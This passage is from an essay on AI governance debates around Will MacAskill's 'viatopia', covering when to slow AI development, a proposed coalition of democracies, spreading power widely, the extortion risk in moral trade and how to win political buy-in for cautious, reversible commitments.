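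Even with that priority, he doesn't want AI companies to stop training new models now. He argues that a pause would let less careful developers catch up and let everyone stockpile chips, making progress faster and more dangerous when it resumed. He would slow AI development once AI systems are doing much of the research on AI. A panel of experts, perhaps including some sceptics, would announce that AI had crossed a defined threshold, and governments would then meet to decide what to do.

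That plan is closer to a target than anything on his list, because it has a trigger and somebody to judge it. A common objection is that a country that slows down will lose its lead. Forethought's Avi Parrack argued in October 2026 that the United States has room to slow down, because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power.

Tristan Katz, another commenter, thought that a positive vision was the wrong framing for something so risky, and that any such vision should warn people to try to delay it. Jonas Hallgren answered that people respond better to an alternative than to "don't do this". They may both be right. A vision that includes a low risk of catastrophe can recommend delay, but readers who remember only the abundance will miss that recommendation.

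### Who holds power in the meantime

Safety also conflicts with spreading power widely. Each group that could build a dangerous AI system or a biological weapon adds another chance of disaster, so some people who worry about extinction want one actor in charge.

MacAskill disagrees because any single actor probably has mistaken moral views, people who rise to total power tend to be worse than average, and rulers without equals hear too few objections to improve. As a compromise, he has explored a coalition of democracies that would build superintelligence together. Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, explains that one democracy could well turn authoritarian during the transition, but several are unlikely to do so at once. The coalition would still shut out most of the world, and MacAskill admits that this kind of project is in tension with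 his fear of power grabs.

He also wants power spread widely because he expects compromise to work better than agreement. Suppose some people mainly want to protect life on Earth, while others want to fill distant star systems with happy people. Each group could get almost everything it wanted by leaving the other alone. Trade works less well between groups that want the same star systems for different kinds of happiness.

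This approach also rewards threats. If vegetarians paid farmers to close cruel farms, someone could plan an even crueller farm in order to be paid not to open it. MacAskill calls extortion his biggest worry about the approach, and he has no solution yet.

### Getting people to agree

Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, divides the political problem in two. People must first accept that society should reflect before making large changes that are hard to reverse, and then act on the resulting recommendations.

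Arel is hopeful about both. Most people are content once their main needs are met, so an AI-rich society could satisfy them and still move carefully. Leaders of several AI companies signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which call for planning advanced AI with great care. Governments already say they want technology to be safe and beneficial. But Arel also sees that a country adopting viatopia alone might fall behind less cautious rivals, so it would need international agreements.

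The signatures are poor evidence because the same companies have since raced to build the technology. Arel acknowledges that each may believe it can protect the public only by winning. Readers of Forethought's newsletter were more doubtful. One saw too little public will to slow down, and another complained that MacAskill's "we" assumes humanity can hold a productive discussion, which it has seldom done.

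Getting a society to act on a good conclusion may be harder than reaching one. MacAskill says that people often accept every argument for giving to charity and then give nothing. A society could likewise reflect for fifty years, reach an excellent conclusion and ignore it.

Smaller commitments might be easier to get. A parliament that wanted to keep options open could promise that until 2035 it would approve only AI contracts and treaties that a later parliament could cancel within two years. Auditors could check compliance, and the promise would rule out handing the courts or the electricity grid to a system that nobody else could replace. Supporters of A, B and C could all vote for it. Companies that need twenty years to recover the cost of a power station would object, and so would anyone who wanted a treaty on dangerous AI that no later government could leave.
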